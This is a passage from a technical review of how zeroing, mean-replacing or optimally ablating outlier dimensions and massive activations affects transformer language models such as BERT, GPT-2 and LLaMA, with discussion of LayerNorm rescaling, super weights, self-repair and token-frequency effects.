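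Zeroing dimension 447 before LayerNorm would remove the same contribution to the first token's key, but LayerNorm would also make the token's other coordinates larger, by up to 108 times if their typical size is 1 and no other huge value remains. The token's value vector, normally much shorter than those of other tokens in the middle layers, would probably grow too. Any attention still directed at the first token would then bring in content that the model normally keeps out.

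According to a footnote in the post, the author avoided changing the value before normalisation because that would shift the vector's mean and so affect every dimension. A stronger reason is that it would also change the standard deviation, which normalisation divides every dimension by. Raising the value from 3,000 to 3,300 leaves the shift caused by the mean almost the same after normalisation, but shrinks the differences between the other dimensions by 9%.

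The same distinction limits Timkey and van Schijndel's final-layer results. They probably zeroed GPT-2's dimensions after the final LayerNorm, so they measured only each dimension's direct contribution to the token scores. A dimension could have almost no influence by that measure and still control the model's confidence through LayerNorm's divisor, as the entropy neurons do.

The muting method that Zhao and colleagues used badly damaged T5-11B, even though it leaves the divisor unchanged. Rescaling can't be the immediate cause of the damage, so the direct contribution evidently matters in that model.

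### Do models use outliers to rescale the rest?

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outlier dimensions serve to rescale the others, which it calls "outlier-driven rescaling". On this account, a large value in one dimension causes RMSNorm to shrink the others, and the model makes little use of the large value itself.

The paper's most direct evidence is the scaling factors in RMSNorm. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters and 2,048 dimensions, dimension 304 was large for all tokens. Most scaling factors were close to 1, but the one for dimension 304 fell as low as 0.004. The paper gives 0.006 as a typical example. An outlier's normalised value can't exceed √2,048, or about 45, so a factor of 0.004 reduces it to at most 0.18.

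The evidence is weaker for attention. The factor of 0.004 comes from a normaliser in front of a feed-forward sublayer, whereas the most extreme factor marked for the normalisers in front of attention is 0.32. An outlier scaled by 0.32 could still have a value of up to 14. Large weights in the next matrix could also compensate for a small scaling factor, so the factors alone don't prove that a sublayer ignores the dimension.

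The paper also derives a bound on the size of the normalised vector. Let r be the outlier's share of the hidden state's length, and let its scaling factor be at most ε times the largest one, written λ_max here. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y) \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

For an outlier of 60 among 767 values of typical size 1, r² is 0.82. If ε is 0.006, the bound is 0.42 λ_max, compared with λ_max if there is no outlier. A larger outlier lowers the bound further, but when ε is 1 the bound doesn't change with r. An outlier always shrinks the other coordinates, but the whole normalised vector gets shorter only if the outlier's own scaling factor is small.

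Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Some runs used gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned factor and reduces the massive activations at the first token. These runs make it easier to see outlier dimensions that are large for most tokens.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
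| Standard, activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, capped at 100 or 10 | | Training diverged |
| Standard, with a bounded function in the feed-forward sublayer | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned amplification before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
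| Gated attention, learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping at 100 makes the standard model impossible to train, but once attention has its own gate, a cap of 10 raises the loss by only 0.003, or 0.3% in perplexity. The paper reports one loss per setting without the spread between runs, so a difference this small could be noise. A model trained with a cap can also adapt to it, unlike a model that has a dimension zeroed after training.

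Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a function that treats each dimension separately, so a large value can't rescale the others. The outliers nearly disappeared, and the loss rose by 0.25. But the model could only be trained at about a ninth of the standard learning rate, which may account for some of the increase. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no such increase when they made the same replacement in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for their standard model, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153. These results make it doubtful that models generally need outliers to rescale other dimensions.

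The learned amplification is more convincing evidence that the model uses large values to increase the divisor. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each dimension by a trainable number just before RMSNorm, so the model could increase the divisor without storing a large value in the residual stream. In the 24.6-billion-parameter version, this number rose to 7.19 for dimension 1326 during training, while the scaling factor after normalisation fell to 0.06 for the same dimension. The model thus amplified the dimension before the division and suppressed it afterwards, which would make little sense if it mainly used the value itself.

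The gate after RMSNorm multiplies each normalised dimension by a learned number between 0 and 1. It reduced the outliers and slightly improved the loss, but a separate gate for every dimension can do much more than rescale the vector. A simpler version with one gate for the whole vector, which isolates rescaling better, reduced the outliers about as much and left performance close to the baseline. The model apparently relied less on outlier dimensions when it could control the vector's overall size in another way.

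If this account is right, part of the outlier's function is to control the size of the other coordinates, so the rescaling caused by an ablation is more than a side effect. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why a model would need this control, and they didn't zero an outlier in a trained model while holding the divisor fixed. Their experiments explain why outliers might form during training better than they explain the damage from removing one.

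### Why BERT's scaling factors look different

BERT doesn't consistently have such tiny scaling factors. The factor for dimension 308 is among the largest in layers 8 to 11, and the factor for dimension 381 is small but never falls below 0.185. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* reports that in cased BERT, the scaling factor for the extreme dimension, 557, is among the six largest in the first LayerNorm of each of the first ten layers.

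The position of LayerNorm probably explains much of this. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the scaling factor affects only the sublayer's input, so the outlier can remain large in the residual stream while the sublayer receives a small value. In BERT, the LayerNorm output is both the next sublayer's input and the vector to which that sublayer's output is added, so a tiny scaling factor would shrink the outlier in both the input and the residual stream.

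Gemma 2 supports this explanation, because it also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. According to *the curious case of the bos token*, the scaling factor in that step is typically about 6 for dimension 334, the model's largest. Normalising a sublayer's output can therefore enlarge an outlier in the stream, while normalising only its input can suppress the outlier there.

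Wei and colleagues found BERT's outliers in the same dimensions before and after LayerNorm applies its scaling factors. A large value at dimension 308 therefore shrinks the other coordinates when LayerNorm divides, but in layer 11 the scaling then enlarges 308 instead of suppressing it. If 308's normalised value rises from 0 to 20, the typical size of the other outputs falls from about 0.82 to 0.57, while the length of the whole output grows from about 23 to 37 (ignoring biases). The next layer's queries, keys and values are computed from an output that includes the enlarged outlier, so zeroing it can remove a large direct contribution before any rescaling takes place.

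## How can lost function be told apart from disturbed activations?

Zeroing an outlier dimension can harm a model in two ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls them deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later layers lose information they use about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value gives them misleading information. It may resemble the normal value for some other input, or it may form a combination with the rest of the vector that never occurred in training. Replacing a typical value of 60 with zero could easily create such a combination, especially as the next normalisation may enlarge all the other values. The rise in loss after a zero ablation includes both kinds of harm, but researchers can partly separate them by varying the ablation.

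### Replacing the value with its average

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of two Llama models either to zero or to their means. The second method, mean ablation, removes the variation in these activations between inputs but hardly changes the normaliser's divisor. The table shows perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
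|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | 5.47 | Infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Replacing these values with their mean works so well because they barely vary. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the variation was only 1.1%. The models evidently need a huge value in that place, but its exact size doesn't matter, so the collapse after zeroing can't be due to lost information about the particular text. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which are fixed numbers that the model adds regardless of the input.

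Mean ablation doesn't show how the model uses the constant. Later layers may use the value directly, or it may matter only because it keeps the token's other coordinates small after normalisation. Replacing the value with its mean preserves both effects. Sun and colleagues also inserted the mean only at tokens that normally have a massive activation, which preserved the contrast between those tokens and the rest.

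Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 17 models with massive activations. With the mean inserted, WikiText perplexity stayed within 0.02 of the original in all of them. The effect of zeroing varied enormously:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B (Meta) | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
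| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Zeroing dimension 447 of GPT-2 small raises its loss by only 0.005. This is surprising because removing the first token's huge value at that dimension could enlarge the token's other coordinates about 100-fold. Either GPT-2 tolerates a severe disturbance at one token, or the ablation removed less than it seems to.

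The ablation may well have been incomplete in some models, since it changes the value only where it first appears. Owen and colleagues note that massive activations build up gradually over many layers in OPT and Phi-2, and zeroing them harmed neither model. Models in which the value jumps to full size within a few layers and then stays constant tended to collapse after zeroing. Owen and colleagues call this pattern weak, with exceptions such as Gemma-7B, but one would expect it if later layers in the gradual models write most of the value again.

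GPT-2 probably does depend less on its massive activations, though. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, zeroed all the massive values that feed-forward sublayers write, not only the earliest. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 14.80 to just 14.91. (One of the values was at dimension 1591, so this must have been the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 dimensions.)

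The same study includes a "mean" replacement that raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 5.57 to 1.1 million. This need not contradict Sun and colleagues, because Raman and colleagues inserted the mean of the whole tensor, taken across all dimensions and tokens. That mean should be close to zero and unrelated to the usual value at that position, so this was effectively a second zero ablation.

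Massive activations begin as a spike in the feed-forward sublayer's internal vector, which an output matrix turns into the sublayer's update. In another experiment, Raman and colleagues zeroed this spike in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The largest value in the update fell from 328 to 24, but perplexity rose only from 5.57 to 6.24. When they instead zeroed the massive values after the output matrix, perplexity rose to 1.1 million. Both interventions remove the massive values, so their absence alone can't explain the collapse.

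A possible explanation is that the spike also changes all the other dimensions. Zeroing only the massive values leaves those other changes in place, and the next normalisation enlarges them, whereas zeroing the spike removes all the changes at once. Most of the damage would then come from disturbed activations. The result still needs repeating, because the experiment used only 100 text samples and the paper reports two different WikiText perplexities (5.57 and 7.83) for the same intact model.

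### Does the result carry over to outlier dimensions?

The value of an outlier dimension may change a good deal from one token to the next. Mean ablation then removes much more than it does from a massive activation. The average squared value of any dimension splits into a constant part and a varying part:

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \mu^2 + s^2$$

Here μ is the dimension's mean over many tokens and s is its standard deviation. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, the constant part is 99.7% of the total. At the other extreme, a dimension that is +60 on half the tokens and −60 on the rest has a mean of zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are the same.

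Averaging over the wrong tokens causes a similar problem. If a value is 3,000 at the first of 1,024 tokens and near zero elsewhere, its overall mean is about 3, and replacing the first token's value with that mean removes nearly all of it. Owen and colleagues therefore calculated separate means for first tokens and later ones.

Mean ablation would be simple to run in BERT-base. In each layer, setting dimension 308's scaling factor to zero and its bias to the dimension's average output holds the dimension at that average. If the masked-word loss stayed near the intact model's 2.30, the model would need only a constant in that dimension. A loss near 3.33, the result of zeroing, would suggest that the differences between tokens matter. The answer may depend on the layer, since dimension 308 probably varies much less across tokens in layer 1 than in layer 9. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's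 outliers only by zeroing them, and no later study appears to have replaced them with their averages.

The closest known parallel to BERT's outliers may be in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that writes text by filling in masked tokens. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's dimension 3848 is large at every position and up to five times the size of the next largest. Removing it made the model repeat itself endlessly on school maths problems, while removing the largest dimension of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly. The paper likens LLaDA's dimension to a constant bias because its activations look steady. Mean ablation would test this directly by replacing those activations with their average.

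Raman and colleagues replaced outlier weights, rather than activations, with averages in LLaMA-3.2-3B. They selected channels (rows of a weight matrix, or single scaling factors) that lay more than 6, 4 or 2 standard deviations from the norm, set them to an average value, and measured perplexity on WikiText. The intact model's perplexity was 7.83.

| Weights replaced | Beyond 6 | Beyond 4 | Beyond 2 |
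|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser scaling factors, outliers | 8.35 | 11.42 | 61.95 |
| Normaliser scaling factors, random | 7.83 | 7.91 | 8.04 |
| Query, key and value weights, outliers | 7.84 | 7.92 | 10.97 |
| Query, key and value weights, random | 7.83 | 7.84 | 14.04 |
| Feed-forward weights, outliers | 7.83 | 7.91 | 15.38 |
| Feed-forward weights, random | 7.83 | 7.85 | 9.50 |

The unusual scaling factors clearly matter to this model. But setting them to the average is not a mean ablation of the hidden state, because the dimension still varies from token to token. It may even have the opposite effect in models whose outlier dimensions have tiny scaling factors, since raising such a factor to the average would let a large value into sublayers that normally receive a small one.

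### Choosing the least harmful constant

The mean can mislead a model too. If a dimension is usually either 10 or 50, its mean of 30 is a value that later layers rarely receive. Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a),\; M(x)\big)\Big]$$

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and the loss measures the difference between them. A constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. Fixing the component at any constant therefore removes the same information, and if one constant gives a higher loss than another, the extra loss must come from spoofing.

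Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so about nine tenths of the zero-ablation damage did not come from deleted information. Zero ablation also ranked the components less reliably. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one they got by replacing a component's output with its output for the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

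The choice of constant doesn't always matter this much. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) set a randomly chosen half of the attention neurons in RoBERTa-large to constant values. The model's accuracy at predicting masked words fell from 73.0% to 48.7% with zeros, 51.1% with means and 52.6% with each neuron's most common value. Most of those neurons' activations centre on zero, so the three constants are nearly the same. The choice should matter most for outlier dimensions, whose activations don't centre on zero.

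Optimal ablation of one BERT dimension requires finding only twelve constants, one per layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating a model's working parts, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The remaining increase in BERT's loss would be a fairer estimate of the effect of removing the dimension's function than the 1.03 increase from zeroing. It would probably still be too high, since even the best constant may disturb the model's activations a little.

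A model may still need a dimension that scores low on this measure. Replacing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations with their means does almost no harm, and optimal ablation would do no more, yet the model collapses without a large value there. Optimal ablation measures only what depends on the input, so it would miss a function such as supplying a constant.

### Comparing disturbances of equal size

The usual control, zeroing randomly chosen dimensions, changes the vector far less than zeroing an outlier does. In the example vector with one value of 60 and 767 values of unit variance, the outlier supplies 82% of the squared length and an ordinary dimension about 0.02%. Even zeroing all 767 ordinary dimensions would move the vector by only 27.7 units, compared with 60 for zeroing the outlier.

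A norm-matched control has to add something to the vector instead. The simplest version adds a random vector 60 units long. Unlike the ablation, this puts about 2.2 units of noise into every dimension, twice the typical size of the ordinary values. It also lengthens the vector from 66 to about 89, so the normaliser shrinks the original values by about a quarter, whereas zeroing the outlier enlarges the remaining values 2.4 times.

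A control can also match the vector's final length, which is 27.7 after the outlier is zeroed. Moving the vector 60 units and ending at that length would require subtracting 82% of the original vector and adding a random vector about 25 units long. The ordinary dimensions would keep less than a fifth of their original size, and the added noise would be about five times as large as what remained. Both controls therefore destroy information that the outlier ablation initially leaves intact. If zeroing the outlier still did more harm than either control, the size of the disturbance could hardly explain the difference. If it did less harm, the result would be hard to interpret.

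In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) measured how GPT-2 small responds to vectors of equal length added in different directions. They added vectors of up to 101 units to the residual stream at layer 6, where two real activations are about 82 units apart on average, and recorded the KL divergence of the predictions over about 2 million tokens. Completely random directions had the least effect. Directions taken from the difference between two other activations had a larger effect, and directions that also subtracted the original activation had a larger effect still.

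Zeroing a dimension removes part of the original activation, so it would probably do more harm than adding a random vector of the same length, even if the dimension had no special role. A fair comparison would remove a different, equally long part of the activation, but when one value dominates the vector, no other part is long enough.

GPT-2 can withstand quite large random vectors. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added a random vector to GPT-2 XL that was as long as a strong steering vector for making text angrier. The output changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before. This makes it more plausible that when removing an outlier damages the model, something specific to the outlier matters. However, both studies changed a single layer, while most of the damaging outlier ablations changed every layer.

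Dividing the damage by the size of the change also doesn't correct the random control. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's activation in small steps from its value for one text to its value for an unrelated text. In Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the output hardly changed at first, then shifted abruptly and levelled off again. The shift was sharper in larger models and after longer training. A change of one unit may stay within a region where the output hardly changes, while a change of 60 units leaves it, so a harmless small ablation is little guide to the effect of a large one.

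### Holding the divisor fixed

The rescaling effect is easier to isolate. Stolfo and colleagues did so for neurons in GPT-2 small by holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. For an outlier dimension, an experimenter would record the mean and standard deviation at every normalisation step of the intact model, then reuse them in the ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, recommend either freezing LayerNorm in this way or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream more than other ablation methods do.

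Their own experiments, on attention heads, show how much a small change in the divisor can matter. Let z be the correct token's score, Δc the change in the head's direct contribution to it, and S and S′ the final divisor before and after the ablation. If nothing else changes, the score changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c$$

If the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the divisor by about 2% (S/S′ = 1.02), then the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the head looks much less important than it is. Zeroing one late head in Pythia-160M, a small GPT-type model, lowered the divisor at all the tokens where the head contributed most, and mean ablation lowered it at 98.75% of them. Averaged over many heads and models, the smaller divisor made up for roughly 30% of the lost contribution, though Rushing and Nanda describe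 this figure as only a rough guide.

For an outlier dimension, the experimenter can take the value out of the sublayer's input, the divisor or both:

| | Divisor includes the outlier | Divisor excludes the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Sublayer receives the outlier | Intact model | Rescaling alone |
| Sublayer receives zero instead | Fixed-scale ablation | Ordinary zero ablation |

If holding the scale fixed reversed most of the increase in loss from removing dimension 308 in BERT-base, rescaling would be the main cause of the damage. If the loss stayed near 3.33, the main cause would be the removal of the dimension's direct contribution. Judging by BERT's weights, a fixed scale should help more when dimension 308 is removed than when 381 is. The muting method that Zhao and colleagues used on T5-11B was close to a fixed-scale ablation, and it did serious damage.

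However, damage under a fixed scale could still come from disturbed activations. In the example with the value of 60, the normalised vector would keep only 18% of its usual squared length, and sublayers never received such short vectors in training. A result showing no damage would also be ambiguous. If the outlier's function is to control the size of the other dimensions, as Qiu and colleagues propose, then a fixed scale replaces that function. The result would then show how the dimension works, and it would be wrong to dismiss the original damage as an artefact.

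### Restoring a lost activation

A rescue experiment restores one thing in a damaged model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-7B in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. One of the model's roughly 7 billion weights, which they call the super weight, is indispensable. It is in the output matrix of an early feed-forward sublayer, where it multiplies an internal spike and produces a massive activation at dimension 3968. Zeroing the super weight shrinks this activation by 75%. The researchers then restored the activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears, while leaving the weight at zero.

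| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | WikiText perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 | 1.74 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 7.10 |
| Super weight zeroed, activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 6.58 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 1.81 |

Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost quality. This holds for accuracy, but restoring the activation removes only about 10% of the added loss. The accuracy figure may also be too high, because two of the seven scores could be copying errors. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the rescued model's score equals the intact model's to two decimal places, while its other five scores remain far below the intact model's. Without those two tests, the recovery is 31%.

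The partial recovery shows that the missing activation causes some of the damage. The rest must have another cause, and the most obvious candidate is the weight's effect on other tokens. The weight helps determine dimension 3968 at every token, but the researchers restored only the massive value. Restoring the dimension at every token could have tested whether small errors at thousands of ordinary tokens do more harm than one huge error.

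The last row of the table controls for size, since some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that size alone does not make a weight critical. All five models they tested collapsed when they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only by magnitude had no measurable effect.

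Their results also show why a rescue can look so different when measured by accuracy rather than loss. Zeroing OLMo-7B's super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing the most likely of four answers is evidently much easier than predicting text, so a model that can no longer write can still pass such a test.

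Work on compression supports the view that a single value is only part of the explanation. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) uses simpler matrices to approximate the matrix that contains LLaMA 2 7B's super weight. Recovering the layer's activations required recovering the super weight, but that alone was not enough. A layer without a super weight behaved in much the same way.

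A similar rescue experiment could show what BERT loses when dimension 308 is removed. An experimenter could zero the dimension in all twelve layers, then restore either its original values, a few layers at a time, or only their average. If the average worked as well as the original values, the model would have been missing a constant.

### Compensation by later layers

Spoofing makes a dimension look more important than it is. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing component, can make it look less important. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with outputs from unrelated text. The correct token's score often fell by less than the head had contributed to it. The compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

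Removing a component can change the output by less than the component contributed, partly because later neurons normally cancel some of what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. The late updates that cancel massive activations could have the same effect. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Raman and colleagues measured −300.5 at dimension 788 of the first token in an early layer and +299.75 at the same position in the last layer. If the late value depends on the early one, removing the early one may leave the final vector almost unchanged, regardless of how it affected the layers in between.

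Some outlier dimensions might therefore contribute more than the small effects of ablating them suggest. To check, an experimenter could zero the dimension while holding the updates of all later sublayers at their original values. This stops those sublayers from compensating, but also from spreading the damage, so it measures only the dimension's direct effect on the predictions. The rise in loss after an ordinary ablation can be larger or smaller than the dimension's contribution.

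### Is the information actually gone?

Deleting a value from one place in a vector doesn't delete the information if the vector also holds it elsewhere. Jiang (2026) therefore argues in *Refit the Probe* that ablating a single direction can't show whether a model needs what that direction represents. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a hidden state, then remove the direction it uses and check whether the model still does its task. Jiang trained a new probe after the removal. In one small model that tracks whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after.

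Suppose a vector stores the same number twice, h = (y, y), and ablation zeroes the first copy, leaving (0, y). If later layers read the first copy, the model fails although the vector still contains y. If they read the second, the model works although it may depend entirely on y. Large damage therefore doesn't prove that information was lost, and small damage doesn't prove that the model can manage without it.

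BERT's hidden states always contain such a second copy, as a consequence of LayerNorm. Normalised values sum to zero before LayerNorm applies the scaling factors γ and biases β, so any one of them equals minus the sum of the others. For an output y and a dimension j, this gives

$$y_j = \beta_j - \gamma_j \sum_{i\neq j}\frac{y_i-\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

If no other scaling factor is zero, the other 767 numbers determine dimension 308 exactly, and a linear probe could compute it from them. Zeroing 308 in the output LayerNorm therefore removes no information from the hidden state. The damage shows that later layers depend on the value being in that slot and can't reconstruct it with their existing weights.

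Jiang instead removes directions one at a time, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance, and then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and a second task about reordering items, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was removed. They lost 78 to 98% in nine of ten cases when the full set was removed, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets. The removal was not always complete, and most of these models had only four layers and 128 dimensions.

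Jiang also matched some random directions to the probe's direction by how much the activations varied along them. Removing these caused a drop of at most 0.4%, so the amount of variation removed didn't explain the damage from removing the probe's direction. The same control would in principle work for outlier dimensions, but it needs another direction with comparable variation. In a hidden state with only one or two extreme dimensions, any such direction would have to include a large share of the outliers.

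## Do the errors after ablation reveal what the dimension does?

A damaged model's mistakes often follow a pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show what the missing dimension did. For example, any damage that leaves a model unsure what to predict could make it overuse common words, so this error doesn't establish that the dimension normally made them less likely. Two studies of outlier dimensions also found different patterns. Without its outliers, BERT predicts common words more often, while most of the newer text generators tested predict them less often. The claim about function is stronger for the newer models, mainly because the researchers also tested what the outliers do on their own.

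### BERT's guesses without 308 and 381

Puccetti and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and counted how often BERT-base predicted each token. Zeroing both outlier dimensions in every layer made BERT predict tokens that were common in its training data more often and rare ones less often. RoBERTa behaved similarly, and overused its end-of-sequence marker in particular.

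The evidence is a pair of scatter plots for each model, with no number for the size of the shift and no control that zeroes random dimensions. That control would probably have shown no shift, because zeroing random dimensions barely changes BERT's loss. A more useful comparison would be a BERT damaged in some unrelated way until its loss matched that of the ablated model. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the shift is specific to the outliers.

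Token frequency may not fully explain the errors either. With both outliers ablated, BERT also guessed more nouns, punctuation marks, symbols and adpositions (words such as "in" and "of"). Punctuation marks and adpositions are among the most common tokens in English, but most individual nouns are rare.

### Why damaged models fall back on common words

A model without access to the context would minimize cross-entropy loss by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as networks' inputs become less like the training data, their outputs often move towards this kind of prediction, the best one that doesn't depend on the input. Zeroing an outlier in every layer gives the later layers inputs very unlike those they had in training, so we would expect a shift towards common words even if the outlier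 had nothing to do with word frequency.

Language models also do this without any damage. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident the model was, the closer its predictions came to the token frequencies in its training text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured the tendency more directly. They found a single direction in the output space of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that approximately encodes token frequency, and used it to split each prediction into two factors:

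$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\; L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

Here p_freq is the token's overall frequency and L is the part of the prediction that comes from the rest of the final vector. Frequency has its full weight when λ is 1, and this direction has no influence when λ is 0. Over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the Llama models processed more text. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and it jumped again when they spliced in a passage from a different article. Llama evidently relies more on frequency when the context doesn't help predict the next token, and internal damage that destroys information about the context could plausibly have the same effect.

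Damage to other parts of a model can also produce this shift toward frequent words. Li, Knopman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-D*, zeroed half of the attention value weights in various layers of GPT-2 small to imitate the language of people with dementia. They compared the words it generated before and after, excluding function words such as "the". Average word frequency rose significantly in three of five versions of the experiment, rose slightly in one and fell slightly in one. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, saw a similar effect when they zeroed weights in five models with about a billion parameters. Damage to one of the feed-forward matrices often reduced the output to punctuation or repeated function words. Roll, Kries and colleagues treat such errors as the result of a stress test and do not infer a component's normal function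 from them.

BERT also falls back on common words because the LayerNorm in its prediction step has a bias that raises their scores, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. When they removed the bias from BERT-base, the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The vectors to which BERT adds the bias are almost perpendicular to it (the average absolute cosine is 0.08), so most of this push towards common words seems to come from the bias and not from the layers below.

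Ablating the outlier doesn't change that bias. BERT could therefore lose much of its information about the context while the bias still pushes it towards common words as usual. Kobayashi and colleagues used the cased BERT and didn't ablate any outliers, so this explanation for the uncased model is an inference.

A method from Stolfo and colleagues could test whether the shift in frequency causes the extra loss. After ablating a neuron, they restored the part of the token scores that tracks word frequency and measured how much of the change in loss disappeared. If the same correction removed most of the extra loss in BERT, the shift would be the main cause, but if it removed little, the shift would be just one effect of wider damage.

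### Token frequency inside BERT

Puccetti and colleagues also checked whether the two dimensions' values correlate with token frequency in the intact BERT. For each token in the WikiText-2 validation set, they compared the hidden state's value in dimension 308 or 381 with the token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The highest correlation in any layer was about 0.5, far above those for random dimensions. In a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the highest was about 0.3.

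For dimension 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where zeroing the dimension also does the most damage. For 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, but zeroing 308 damages masked prediction most in layers 10 and 11. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 resembles 381 and dimension 77 resembles 308. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that there are two types of outlier. But if a high correlation accompanies severe damage in one dimension and mild damage in another, it does not explain well why removing either one damages the model.

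These correlations concern the tokens BERT reads, not the ones it predicts. A large value at every comma could help later layers recognise commas without making BERT more likely to predict one. Frequency is also hard to separate from position, because each sequence starts and ends with a special marker, and Luo, Kulmizev and Mao linked the outliers to position. Leaving out the special markers did not change the overall trend, so they can't be the whole explanation.

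To test causation, Puccetti and colleagues changed the token frequencies and trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights. The table shows each model's MNLI accuracy before and after removing its most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Intact | Worst outlier removed |
|---|---|---|
| A separator marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
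| Many common tokens replaced with random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common tokens nearly eliminated the damage, which suggests that uneven token frequencies help create harmful outliers. But the replacement also made the text partly nonsensical and the model worse, and each condition had only one training run. Using fewer separators increased the damage, which the researchers suggest may be because that model had only one outlier and relied on it more. The experiment concerns why outliers form, and a dimension that becomes an outlier because some tokens are very common could still serve a purpose unrelated to predicting those tokens.

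### Does BERT lose its attention to special tokens?

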